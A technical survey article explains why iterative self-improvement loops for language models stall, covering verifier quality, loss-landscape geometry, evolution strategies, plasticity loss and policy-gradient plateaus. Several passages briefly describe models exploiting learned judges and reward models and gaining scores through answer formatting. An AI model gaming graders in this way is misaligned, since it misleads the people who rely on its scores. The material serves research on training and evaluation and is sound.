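# Why iterative AI self-improvement stalls: gradient search, local optima and unreliable self-verification

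## How a self-improvement loop works and where it can stall

In a self-improvement loop, an AI model produces outputs, some mechanism scores them, and an update changes the model or the output so that the next attempt should score higher. Developers of language models turned to these loops because good human-written training data is scarce and expensive. The loops often work for a few rounds, but then many stop improving and some get worse, for reasons that differ from loop to loop.

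In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) built a simple self-improvement loop at Google DeepMind. They gave a language model 7,500 competition maths problems with known answers, and the model wrote 32 solutions to each. A program kept the solutions whose final answer was correct, up to ten per problem so that easy problems did not dominate the training data. The researchers trained the original model on these solutions, had the trained model write 32 new solutions per problem, and repeated the process. The model PaLM 2-L solved 41% of separate test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On programming exercises, where test cases checked the solutions, the same method produced most of its gain in the first round, and performance fell in the second.

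### Generate, verify, update

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a self-improvement loop into generation, verification and update. One pass through all three steps is a round.

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. This distribution is called its policy, and the model generates an output by sampling from it at random. If the model always wrote its most probable answer instead, all 32 solutions would be identical and there would be nothing to choose between.

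The verifier scores the samples. In the maths loop, it compares each answer with an answer key. A verifier that uses the true answer is called an oracle. Other loops use a test suite, a second model, or the same model prompted to grade its own work from 1 to 10. A trained verifier is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data. Outputs unlike these are called out-of-distribution. For example, a topology proof is out-of-distribution for a grader trained on school algebra, which may give it a confident mark that means very little.

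The update makes high-scoring outputs more likely by adjusting the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on the training examples. In the maths loop, the loss on a kept solution is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a solution with probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 and one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.7. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Rejected solutions don't affect the gradient.

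A self-improvement loop can change more than a model's weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and 2026 and sorts them by what the loop improves. In the most lightweight loops, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it while its weights stay fixed, and the gain is lost when the task ends. Other loops rewrite the prompts, tools and code around the model, and those changes last. Some loops revise the verifier. A smaller group of systems works on research itself, proposing experiments, running them and deciding what to keep. When no weights change, the loop updates by replacing the old draft, prompt or program with a higher-scoring one.

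How much outside help a loop may have and still count as self-improvement is a matter of definition. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, ask that it run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on the ones before, and they allow separate reward models and automatic checkers. The maths loop passes, although people wrote its answer key. A closed loop is narrower: every score in it comes from the model itself, with no answer key, tests or tools. (Chen and colleagues use the phrase for something else, a loop that runs without human review.)

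### When a round helps

Write $J_t$ for the average true quality of the model's outputs at the start of round $t$, and $J_t^{\text{kept}}$ for the average true quality of the outputs that pass the verifier. The round changes quality by

$$J_{t+1}-J_t=\underbrace{\left(J_t^{\text{kept}}-J_t\right)}_{\text{gained by filtering}}-\underbrace{\left(J_t^{\text{kept}}-J_{t+1}\right)}_{\text{lost in the update}}$$

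This is true by definition, but it shows that a round improves the model only if filtering gains more quality than the update loses. Song and colleagues state this as a guarantee that if the trained model lands within $\varepsilon$ of the filtered outputs, the round gains at least the filtering gain (the generation–verification gap) minus $\varepsilon$.

Suppose 40 of 100 sampled answers are right. The verifier keeps 50, of which 30 are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 60%. If the model trained on those 50 then answers 55% correctly, the update has lost 5 points, leaving a net gain of 15 points for the round. If a worse verifier keeps 50 answers of which only 20 are right, accuracy stays at 40% after filtering, and the same 5-point loss leaves the model at 35%.

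The loss in the update can also be negative. Song and colleagues trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that were more accurate after the first round than the filtered answers they had trained on. The models had learned to put the answer in the format that the marking program required. Lenient marking gave higher accuracy than strict marking before the round, but the difference disappeared afterward. A jump in accuracy in the first round is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

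Filtering has a limit of its own, because it only reweights what the model already produces. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$,

$$\pi_t^{\text{kept}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy and $w$ the weight that the verifier's score earns, here 1 or 0. An output with zero probability keeps zero probability under any verifier. A merely rare one fares little better in practice. If the model finds the right solution once in a thousand tries, 32 samples include it about 3% of the time.

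So a round can fail to help in one of three places.

| What fails | Effect on the round | What a perfect verifier would change |
|---|---|---|
| The search cannot reach the better point | Filtering gains something, and the update loses as much or more | Little: good outputs are already marked, but training does not move the model to them and keep it there |
| The outputs no longer contain anything better | Filtering gains nothing, whatever the scores | Nothing: there is no better candidate to pick |
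| The verifier cannot recognise what is better | Filtering gains nothing or does harm, although better outputs are among the samples | The filtering gain returns |

Lin's 2026 paper from Meta, *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, describes a clear case of a model improving and then losing the gain through further updates. Lin trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming, with a reward that depended only on whether an automatic grader accepted the code. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. A bad verifier is a poor explanation for the collapse, because the training rewarded the same measure that collapsed. The 200-step result comes from a single run, but shorter runs in sequence, with several random seeds and two model sizes, showed the same rise and fall. Penalties for moving the parameters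 too far did not prevent the fall.

A self-improvement loop can stall when the model runs out of new correct solutions to learn from. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which started this line of research for language models, trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. Improvement ended once the model solved no new training problems, because failed attempts supplied no training signal. To get more solutions, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that reached that answer, and trained it on the reasoning as though there had been no hint. This helped, but when Singh and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, they got many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. Checking the final answer cannot catch such solutions, so the hints made verification harder.

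The categories also overlap over time. Lin interprets the collapse as the result of continued training narrowing the policy around a few brittle patterns, so that damage from one update left poorer outputs for the next. When a loop edits a program instead of weights, a stuck search is hard to distinguish from exhausted outputs, because the candidate programs are both the loop's outputs and the steps of its search.

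### Two other ways to divide the failures

Schaul's position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) makes a similar division, starting from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. It considers a system that receives nothing from outside once it is running. An observer judges the agent inside but cannot pass those judgements to it, so the agent has to learn from an internal stand-in for the observer's standard. Schaul argues that the agent could master any capability if its feedback is informative and agrees with the observer, its experience is broad enough, and it has sufficient capacity and resources.

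The feedback condition corresponds to the verifier. Schaul points out that reinforcement learning can use feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself. A reward model trained on human preferences lets the system run without people, but the reward model can be exploited and is weak on out-of-distribution data.

Coverage corresponds to what the outputs contain and to part of the search. Even if feedback never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, the agent may still not find the better one.

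Capacity is the loosest match. Schaul treats it as a practical limit that growing computing power may remove, because fairly simple algorithms have succeeded at scale. The successes cited are mostly in games and formal mathematics, where the score is exact. Lin's result does not refute the claim, since models of 3 and 7 billion parameters are small. But it is a reason not to blame every failure of the update on a lack of resources, because more capacity does not necessarily provide a better path through the parameters.

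Chen and colleagues name four failure modes. The self-confirming loop is a problem with the verifier, which shares weights and therefore errors with the generator, so the loop rewards the mistakes the model is most confident about. The next two are problems with the outputs. In collapse, a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs loses the rare parts of its distribution. In diversity collapse, the range of problems or answers shrinks. The fourth, frame lock-in, falls outside the accounting above. The loop works correctly but optimizes an objective that is no longer worth pursuing, so the fault lies in how $J$ was chosen.

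None of the four is a failure of search. Chen and colleagues discuss Lin's experiment and conclude that training dynamics can wreck a loop even when the reward is not at fault, yet they list it under diversity collapse. That is understandable in a survey organised around verifiers, but it leaves a gap in explaining why loops stall, because a better verifier would not have rescued Lin's run.

Their main claim concerns how far a loop can go with a given verifier. They rank verifiers in four grades:

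- Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, accept only what is valid, so a loop can run for many rounds without admitting a false improvement.
- Execution feedback, such as tests and compilers, is reliable but incomplete, since a wrong program can pass every test.
- Learned judges, including reward models and language models that grade, are limited by their own competence, and training can exploit their errors.
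- Intrinsic signals, such as the model's confidence or the agreement among its own samples, are the cheapest and the easiest to game.

People keep using the weaker grades of verifier because they cover more kinds of task. According to the survey, though, demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the verifier is stronger. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and their corpus supports no stronger claim. The sample is weighted towards recent work, with 74% of it posted in 2026. Keyword rules did most of the sorting, and one person made the corrections. Strong verifiers also exist mainly for code and mathematics, where experiments are easy to run and publish, so some of the pattern could reflect which tasks researchers choose to study.

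### Stopped, slow or misled

A flat accuracy curve does not by itself show that a loop has stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues ran theirs for 16 rounds on whole-number addition and reached 89.5% accuracy, starting from a model that got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right when given only worked examples. Someone who stopped after three rounds would have seen a small part of that gain. The rise from 41% to 41.9% in the DeepMind maths loop could be slow progress or noise, because Singh and colleagues saw similar unexplained variation elsewhere in the same work and could not afford repeat runs. Measuring the filtering gain directly is more informative. When it is near zero, as Song and colleagues found after two or three rounds of self-grading, the model has nothing to learn from more rounds of the same kind.

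The worst case is a loop whose score keeps rising while true quality falls. In the DeepMind programming loop, performance on the training problems rose every round, but performance on the test problems dropped in the second, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of exercises. Chen and colleagues describe a system called A-Evolve-Training, which ran all of the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. Partway through, its internal development score was reaching new highs while its external results stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to count a high internal score against a candidate. It could do this because it had external results for comparison, which a closed loop lacks.

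Without true answers to check against, the usual training metrics may not show that a loop is getting worse. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 rounds of R-Zero, a loop in which a model sets its own questions and treats its most frequent answer as correct. Accuracy against the true answers peaked at round 4 and was clearly declining from round 9. The spread of rewards, the randomness of the policy and two measures of textual variety all fluctuated without indicating the decline. Wang and colleagues propose training a small model on the previous round's text and measuring how much harder the new round's text is for it to predict. In their run, this measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. They suggest halting when it stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. The measure takes little compute and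 can give early warning, but it detects whether text is new rather than better, so a round full of novel mistakes would also raise it.

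## Gradient search in billions of dimensions

Training a model with 7 billion parameters means searching a space of 7 billion dimensions, one for each parameter. The loss over that space is non-convex, so a downhill path may end somewhere other than the lowest point. People often suppose that a self-improvement loop stalls because training has reached a local optimum, a point from which no small change lowers the loss although a lower point exists further away.

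The picture of gradient search trapped in a local optimum comes from drawings in one or two dimensions, where it is roughly right. A smooth random curve almost always levels off at a dip or a peak, so about half of its level points are traps. In billions of dimensions such traps are rare, and other difficulties matter more.

### Why most level points have a way down

Where the gradient is zero, the loss nearby depends on how the surface curves:

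$$L(\theta^*+\Delta)\approx L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i v_i^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the level point, $v_i$ is the distance moved along the $i$-th of $N$ perpendicular directions, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along it. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If all of them are positive, the point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, and the loss falls along the directions with negative curvature. The surface $5x^2-y^2$ has a saddle point at the origin. It rises along $x$ and falls along $y$, so anyone who tried only steps along $x$ would mistake the origin for a minimum.

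Suppose each curvature is positive or negative on the toss of a fair coin. The chance that all $N$ are positive is $2^{-N}$, which is about one in a thousand for ten dimensions and $8\times10^{-31}$ for a hundred. Even this is too generous, because the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent. They repel each other like electric charges on a line, and squeezing them all onto one side of zero is much harder than winning $N$ coin tosses. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, calculated how fast the probability falls. For large symmetric matrices of random real numbers it behaves like

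$$P(\text{all }\lambda_i>0)\sim e^{-\frac{\ln 3}{4}N^2}$$

At $N=100$ this is about $10^{-1193}$.

Local minima do exist, despite the coin-toss argument, because the odds that a direction leads up depend on the loss. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues drew on a finding from statistical physics that, on random surfaces, the higher the loss at a level point, the larger the share of directions that lead down from it. Near the lowest possible loss, almost all directions lead up, so local minima cluster there, and minima with much higher loss are exponentially rare.

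A neural network's loss has structure that a random surface lacks. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so every solution has many exact copies elsewhere in the space. Many other changes to the weights barely affect the output, so many curvatures are near zero. Dauphin and colleagues tested the theory on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. They located level points with Newton's method, which converges to saddle points as well as minima. Loss at these points rose with the share of downward directions, as predicted, but the curvatures did not follow the predicted distribution, and many were zero. The exact probabilities above should therefore not be applied to real networks.

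Bad local minima can also occur in real networks. *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2018) gives a computer-assisted proof that networks with 6 to 20 hidden units can have them even when a perfect solution exists. In the paper's experiments, giving the network slightly more units than the task needed made these minima much less common. Language models have far more capacity than most tasks in a self-improvement loop need, so these minima are less of a concern for them, though no theorem rules them out.

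Saddle points slow training down. With a step size of 0.1 and a downward curvature of 1, each step multiplies the distance from the saddle by 1.1, so the distance grows a thousandfold in 73 steps. With a curvature of 0.001, the same growth takes about 69,000 steps. The search is then on a plateau, a region where the gradient is so small that progress is very slow, and a graph of the loss looks the same as it would at a local minimum. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing each component of the step by the size of the curvature, regardless of its sign, so that the search speeds up along flat directions and still moves away from the saddle. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that small random nudges are enough to escape saddle points when the loss is smooth, and that the number of steps needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number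 of dimensions. Ordinary training already contains some noise because each step uses a random batch of examples.

Researchers have also revised the idea that separate training runs end in separate regions of low loss. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding paths of low loss between networks trained from different random starting points. The paper hypothesizes that all the solutions found by gradient training belong to one connected region. Most of the evidence came from classifiers until *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reported such paths in generative models and in contrastive ones, which learn by telling matching pairs from mismatched pairs. These paths join solutions that are already good, and the algorithm needs both endpoints to build one, so they provide little evidence about whether a model stuck at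 mediocre performance has an easy route to something better.

### The landscape around a language model

The loss landscape around a trained language model is flat in most directions and extremely steep in a few. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in random directions and reran tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed the same up to a certain distance, beyond which the models lost every ability tested. For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, they established with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. They then searched for the most damaging direction, and even a short move along it destroyed the model's abilities.

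The flat floor comes partly from how the researchers measured performance. Each test marks an answer right or wrong, and a small change in the weights can shift the model's confidence without changing the answer. When the researchers used likelihoods instead, the landscape was smooth. This helps loops that train on kept solutions, because their loss depends on the probability of each solution, so it has a slope even where accuracy is flat. Reward-driven training is more exposed to flat regions, since its gradient can vanish when all the sampled answers earn the same reward.

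### Searching without the gradient

The simplest way to update a model without computing a gradient is to nudge every parameter at random and keep the change if the score improves. This looks hopeless in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, or 0.000012 for 7 billion parameters. A random step one unit long therefore moves about 0.000012 units along the gradient, and half the time it moves in the wrong direction. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this near-perpendicularity makes unguided search over all of a language model's weights ineffective and unstable, and restricts the search to a small space built from known descent directions.

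The search it criticises is an evolution strategy. This method makes $N$ copies of the model, adds different random noise to each, scores them and combines the noise into one step:

$$\text{step}=\alpha\cdot\frac{Z_1\epsilon_1+Z_2\epsilon_2+\dots+Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$ (before scaling), $\alpha$ is the step size, and $Z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the copy scored above or below the average. A bad copy has a negative weight, so the model moves away from its noise.

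Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to every parameter of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on models with at most a few million parameters. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 10% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning result with the same number of evaluated examples was 32.5%. It came from GRPO, a common method that rewards each sampled answer relative to the others for the same prompt.

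The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved 0.1% of the puzzles before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to at most 0.5%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4%. Filtering cannot help much in a self-improvement loop when the model almost never produces a correct answer. Changing the weights before sampling creates slightly different models, some of which may produce correct answers that the original practically never would.

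The large advantage on Countdown may not carry over to other set-ups. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), Hoy, Wang and Pan compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, with 200 training examples per task, and the accuracies (in per cent) were much closer:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 steps | Evolution strategy, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
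| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

The two methods reached these similar scores with very different weights. After training on Countdown, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Even so, models on the straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as the solutions themselves.

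Almost all the extra distance was random drift. Hoy and colleagues predict that drift will have a length of about $\alpha\sqrt{dT/N}$. With their step size $\alpha = 0.00075$, $d = 4$ billion parameters, $T = 100$ steps and $N = 30$ copies, the formula gives 86.6, and they measured 87.3. Drift has side effects. After training on all four tasks in turn, the evolution strategy's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's had risen slightly to 78.3%.

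### Why wasted movement costs so little

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain how a search can succeed when nearly all its movement is irrelevant. The useful part of a step, along the gradient, has an expected length of up to $\alpha$ regardless of the number of parameters. The perpendicular part has a length of about $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves some 15,000 units sideways for every useful unit. The expected gain in reward $R$ from one step is roughly

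$$\mathbb E[\Delta R]\approx \alpha\,c\,\lVert g\rVert-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(Q)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the reward and $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the copies' scores reflect their movement along it. The last term is the cost of sideways movement. In it, $\operatorname{tr}(Q)$ adds up the downward curvature of the reward over all directions. The number of parameters matters only through this sum, and flat directions contribute nothing to it. If the reward curves in only a few thousand directions, the weights can drift in all the others for free.

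Several papers suggest that pretrained models are like this. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that adjusting a small number of coordinates could fine-tune a model about as effectively as adjusting all its parameters. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes TinyLoRA, which can reduce the trainable part of a model to a single number, and reports that very small updates of this kind keep most of the reasoning gain of full reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models. *CurvZO* (2026) uses the unevenness directly by concentrating its changes on the tiny subset of parameters where curvature is high. It is a zeroth-order method, which means it estimates slopes by running the model with altered weights.

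Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 800 fixed problems and 30 copies per step. Partway through the 500 steps, all 30 copies began to score worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. This complicates any attempt to detect a local optimum. The copies' noise vectors are nearly the same length, so moving away from the current weights lowers each copy's score by a similar amount. Comparing the copies with each other cancels most of that drop and leaves information about which directions are better.

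Training had not reached a local optimum, even though all 30 random neighbours tried were worse than the original. With noise a tenth as large, some neighbours beat the original, but training made much less progress because small irregularities in the scores hid the differences between good and bad directions.

### How many nearby models are better

Some random changes to a large model's weights improve its performance on a task. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and counted how often performance on a task improved. The share of changes that helped rose steadily with model size. Most of the improved copies were better at one task and worse at others.

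Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that has no sequence of steps. It generates up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, keeps the 50 that do best on the training problems, and takes a majority vote among their answers. With the same training computation, it matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies in most of their tests.

Some of that success comes from the voting. In the main comparison, the models trained by reinforcement learning answered each question only once. When Gan and Isola gave those models and the evolution strategy 50 votes too, all of them reached about 79% on Countdown with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the success also comes from formatting, as did some of Song and colleagues' first-round gains. On a test of school mathematics, 19.0 percentage points of one model's score came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from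 problems it had previously got wrong.

The results also don't fit easily with the flat basin that Chen, Wei and colleagues describe, since the noise here was half as large as the noise that left their safety score unchanged. The choice of task may explain some of the difference. A model that already refuses almost every harmful request can barely improve on a safety test, whereas most of these models could still improve a lot on Countdown.

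Random guessing needs a strong starting point. It achieved almost nothing with untrained networks and did not improve a GPT-2 model of 0.1 billion parameters. Gains also levelled off as the number of guesses and the size of the models increased. Gan and Isola suggest that further improvement may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be hard to find. If so, a self-improvement loop could make quick gains from nearby solutions in its first rounds, then face a much harder search.

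### Training again from the last weights

These experiments each train towards a fixed target. In a self-improvement loop, the target changes every round because the model trains on new outputs with new scores. This can help a stuck model, since a point where the loss is flat in one round will usually have a slope in the next. But a network trained repeatedly may become worse at learning, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

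In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in image recognition and reinforcement learning. With standard training methods, deep networks that kept receiving new tasks eventually learned no better than a shallow network. The researchers remedied this by periodically resetting units that contributed little, so that the network always had some fresh ones.

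A later test on language models found a much milder effect. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting those that store the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation. Each cycle included 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, per language. After every cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, which the original was never trained on, and measured how quickly it learned. At first, training on the other languages made most of the models faster at learning Vietnamese, but eventually they all became slower. The two smallest models began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The changes were small, with the largest model improving by just over 1.5% on the measure of learning before it began to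 decline.

The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began followed a rough power law in the number of parameters $P$:

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The law predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, though both figures extrapolate well beyond the models tested. Three small models also declined when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so rotating the languages was not the cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked inside the networks for an explanation and found that one layer had gone largely inactive in some models, but no measurement tracked the decline in every model.

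By this estimate, a few rounds of fine-tuning are far too little training to make a large model lose its plasticity. One round of the DeepMind maths loop used at most 75,000 solutions. At 500 tokens each, that is under 40 million tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 200,000 rounds to reach 9 trillion. But pretraining also counts towards the total and often runs to trillions of tokens, so a loop may begin with a model that has already lost some plasticity. That would make every round less productive, but it would not explain why the third round gains less than the first. Reinforcement learning might also do damage faster than the ordinary text prediction in these experiments, and the power law does not account for that. A loop can avoid accumulating damage by training from the original weights on the latest data each round, as the DeepMind loop did.

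### When the weight search is the limit

For large pretrained models, difficulty finding better weights is probably not what stops most self-improvement loops in their early rounds. Gradient-based reinforcement learning, evolution strategies and random guessing of weights reach similar accuracy on several tasks, which suggests that good weights are not hard to find. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments used fixed scores based on correct answers and none ran a self-improvement loop. It is also weaker for small models and for skills far from the pretraining data.

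When optimisation is the problem, the training loss or reward fails to improve even though the signal is correct. Lin's programming run fits this description, because the grader's rewards themselves rose and then collapsed. The DeepMind programming loop does not, because its updates remained effective on the training problems, and its trouble was probably overfitting.

In a loop that trains on kept solutions, a developer can check this by training two copies of the model on the same round's solutions, one starting from the current weights and one from the original weights. If the run from the original weights reaches a clearly lower loss, the earlier rounds have made the model harder to train. If both runs fit the solutions well but neither model answers new questions better, a better optimiser is unlikely to help, and the developer should examine the solutions and whatever scored them.

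## Flat regions and poor optima in reward-driven training

Training on given answers moves a model towards the right answer however improbable that answer was initially, whereas training on rewards does so only when the model produces the right answer itself. Even if good weights are close by, reward training can stay on a plateau for a very long time because none of the model's own outputs earn a reward that would move it towards them.

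### The policy gradient

Reward-driven training tries to raise the average reward of a model's outputs. A grader's verdict has no slope with respect to the weights, so the usual methods get the slope from the model's probabilities instead. For a prompt $x$ with average reward $J$, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

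Here $r$ is the reward for output $y$, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the change to the weights that makes $y$ more likely. The baseline $b$ is subtracted from every reward, and the difference $r-b$ is the output's advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The baseline does not change the gradient on average, because probabilities sum to one and training cannot raise them all together. But a baseline near the average reward makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. GRPO sets the baseline to the average reward of the group of samples for the same prompt.

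If every sample in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and so is the gradient. This happens whether the samples are all right or all wrong. With a success rate of 0.1%, about 97% of groups of 32 samples produce no gradient.

Such prompts are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of a large set of mathematics training problems within 32 attempts per problem. Many training systems save computing time by discarding groups of attempts with identical scores, which removes the hardest problems from training. A loop that trains on kept solutions also misses these problems, because it has no correct solutions to keep.

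### How long a rare answer takes to grow

Plateaus would occur even if sampling were free and the gradient exact. Language models turn scores called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, each with its own logit, and rewards of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If the right answer has probability $p$, the average reward is also $p$. The gradient is $p(1-p)$ for the right answer's logit and $-p(1-p)$ for the wrong one's, so the gap between the logits grows at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. The probability changes $p(1-p)$ times as fast as the gap, which gives

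$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2$$

When the probability $p$ of the right answer is small, that answer rarely contributes to the average gradient, and softmax turns a change in its logit into only a small change in $p$. Together these effects make $p$ grow at a rate roughly proportional to $p^2$. Training that starts at a small $p$ therefore takes about $1/(2p)$ units of time to leave the flat region, where one unit is ten steps at a step size of 0.1.

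Training on the right answer directly removes one factor of $p$, because the answer is always in the data. The growth rate becomes $2p(1-p)^2$, and the time needed depends only on the logarithm of $p$:

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50% with rewards | Time to reach 50% with the answer given |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 | 7.4 |

Small success probabilities are common when solutions are long. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With twenty steps, it succeeds about once in a million. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes this exponential decay as a central difficulty of exploration in reasoning tasks. In the two-answer model, going from ten steps to twenty makes the plateau about a thousand times longer.

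### A mediocre answer can push out an excellent one

The best answer's probability can also fall, even with an exact gradient and a perfectly honest reward. Suppose a model writes programs and the reward is the share of tests passed. One program passes six tests out of ten, one passes all of them and one passes none. The average reward is 0.5401, and the first moments of training look like this:

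| Answer | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit | Rate of change of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0599 | 0.0539 | 0.0097 |
| Excellent | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.4599 | 0.000046 | −0.0000043 |
| Worthless | 0 | 0.0999 | −0.5401 | −0.0540 | −0.0097 |

Each logit changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. The excellent program has by far the largest advantage, but its probability is so low that the mediocre program's logit rises more than a thousand times as fast. Softmax probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the excellent program becomes less likely relative to the mediocre one even though its logit rises.

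In the equations, the excellent program's probability falls to about one in two million before it recovers. The program overtakes the mediocre one only after about 5.6 million units of time. If the worthless program were removed and its probability given to the mediocre one, the excellent program would overtake after about 12,500 units. A real run with 32 samples per step would produce the excellent program about once in 62,500 steps when its probability is lowest.

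*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) calls this self-trapping. Worthless answers pull the average reward below that of the mediocre answer, so the mediocre answer has a positive advantage and becomes even more dominant. The starting probabilities can greatly affect how long training takes. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three answers, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and starts with 94% of the probability on the worst. With 5% on the best answer and 1% on the second-best, training converged quickly. When those two figures were swapped, training took more than 7,000 steps to escape the second-best answer.

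Mei and Osband propose shrinking the influence of answers that are both rare and worse than average. In the extreme version, the update ignores every answer with a negative advantage. They prove that this can reduce the escape time from potentially exponential to logarithmic in the starting odds. The proof of fast escape requires the best of the $K$ possible answers to start with at least $1/K$ of the probability that lies outside the dominant answer. In the programming example, the threshold is about 3.3%, but the excellent program has 0.01%.

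### What convergence proofs promise

The plateaus in these examples are not local optima. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best possible policy under certain conditions. The policy must be tabular, meaning that every action in every situation has its own logit. Training must use exact gradients and small steps, and every situation must have some positive probability of being the starting point. The proof does not establish how fast training converges, and the paper conjectures that convergence can be exponentially slow.

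Mei, Xiao and colleagues supplied a speed for the case of a single prompt. After $t$ steps, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point in training. With $K$ answers and equal starting probabilities, the bound becomes $5K^2/t$, which is harmless for three answers and useless for the number of essays a language model could write. In the programming example, $c$ is about one in two million, and the bound is above 1 until roughly four trillion steps have passed. Since rewards there run from 0 to 1, the guarantee is empty until then.

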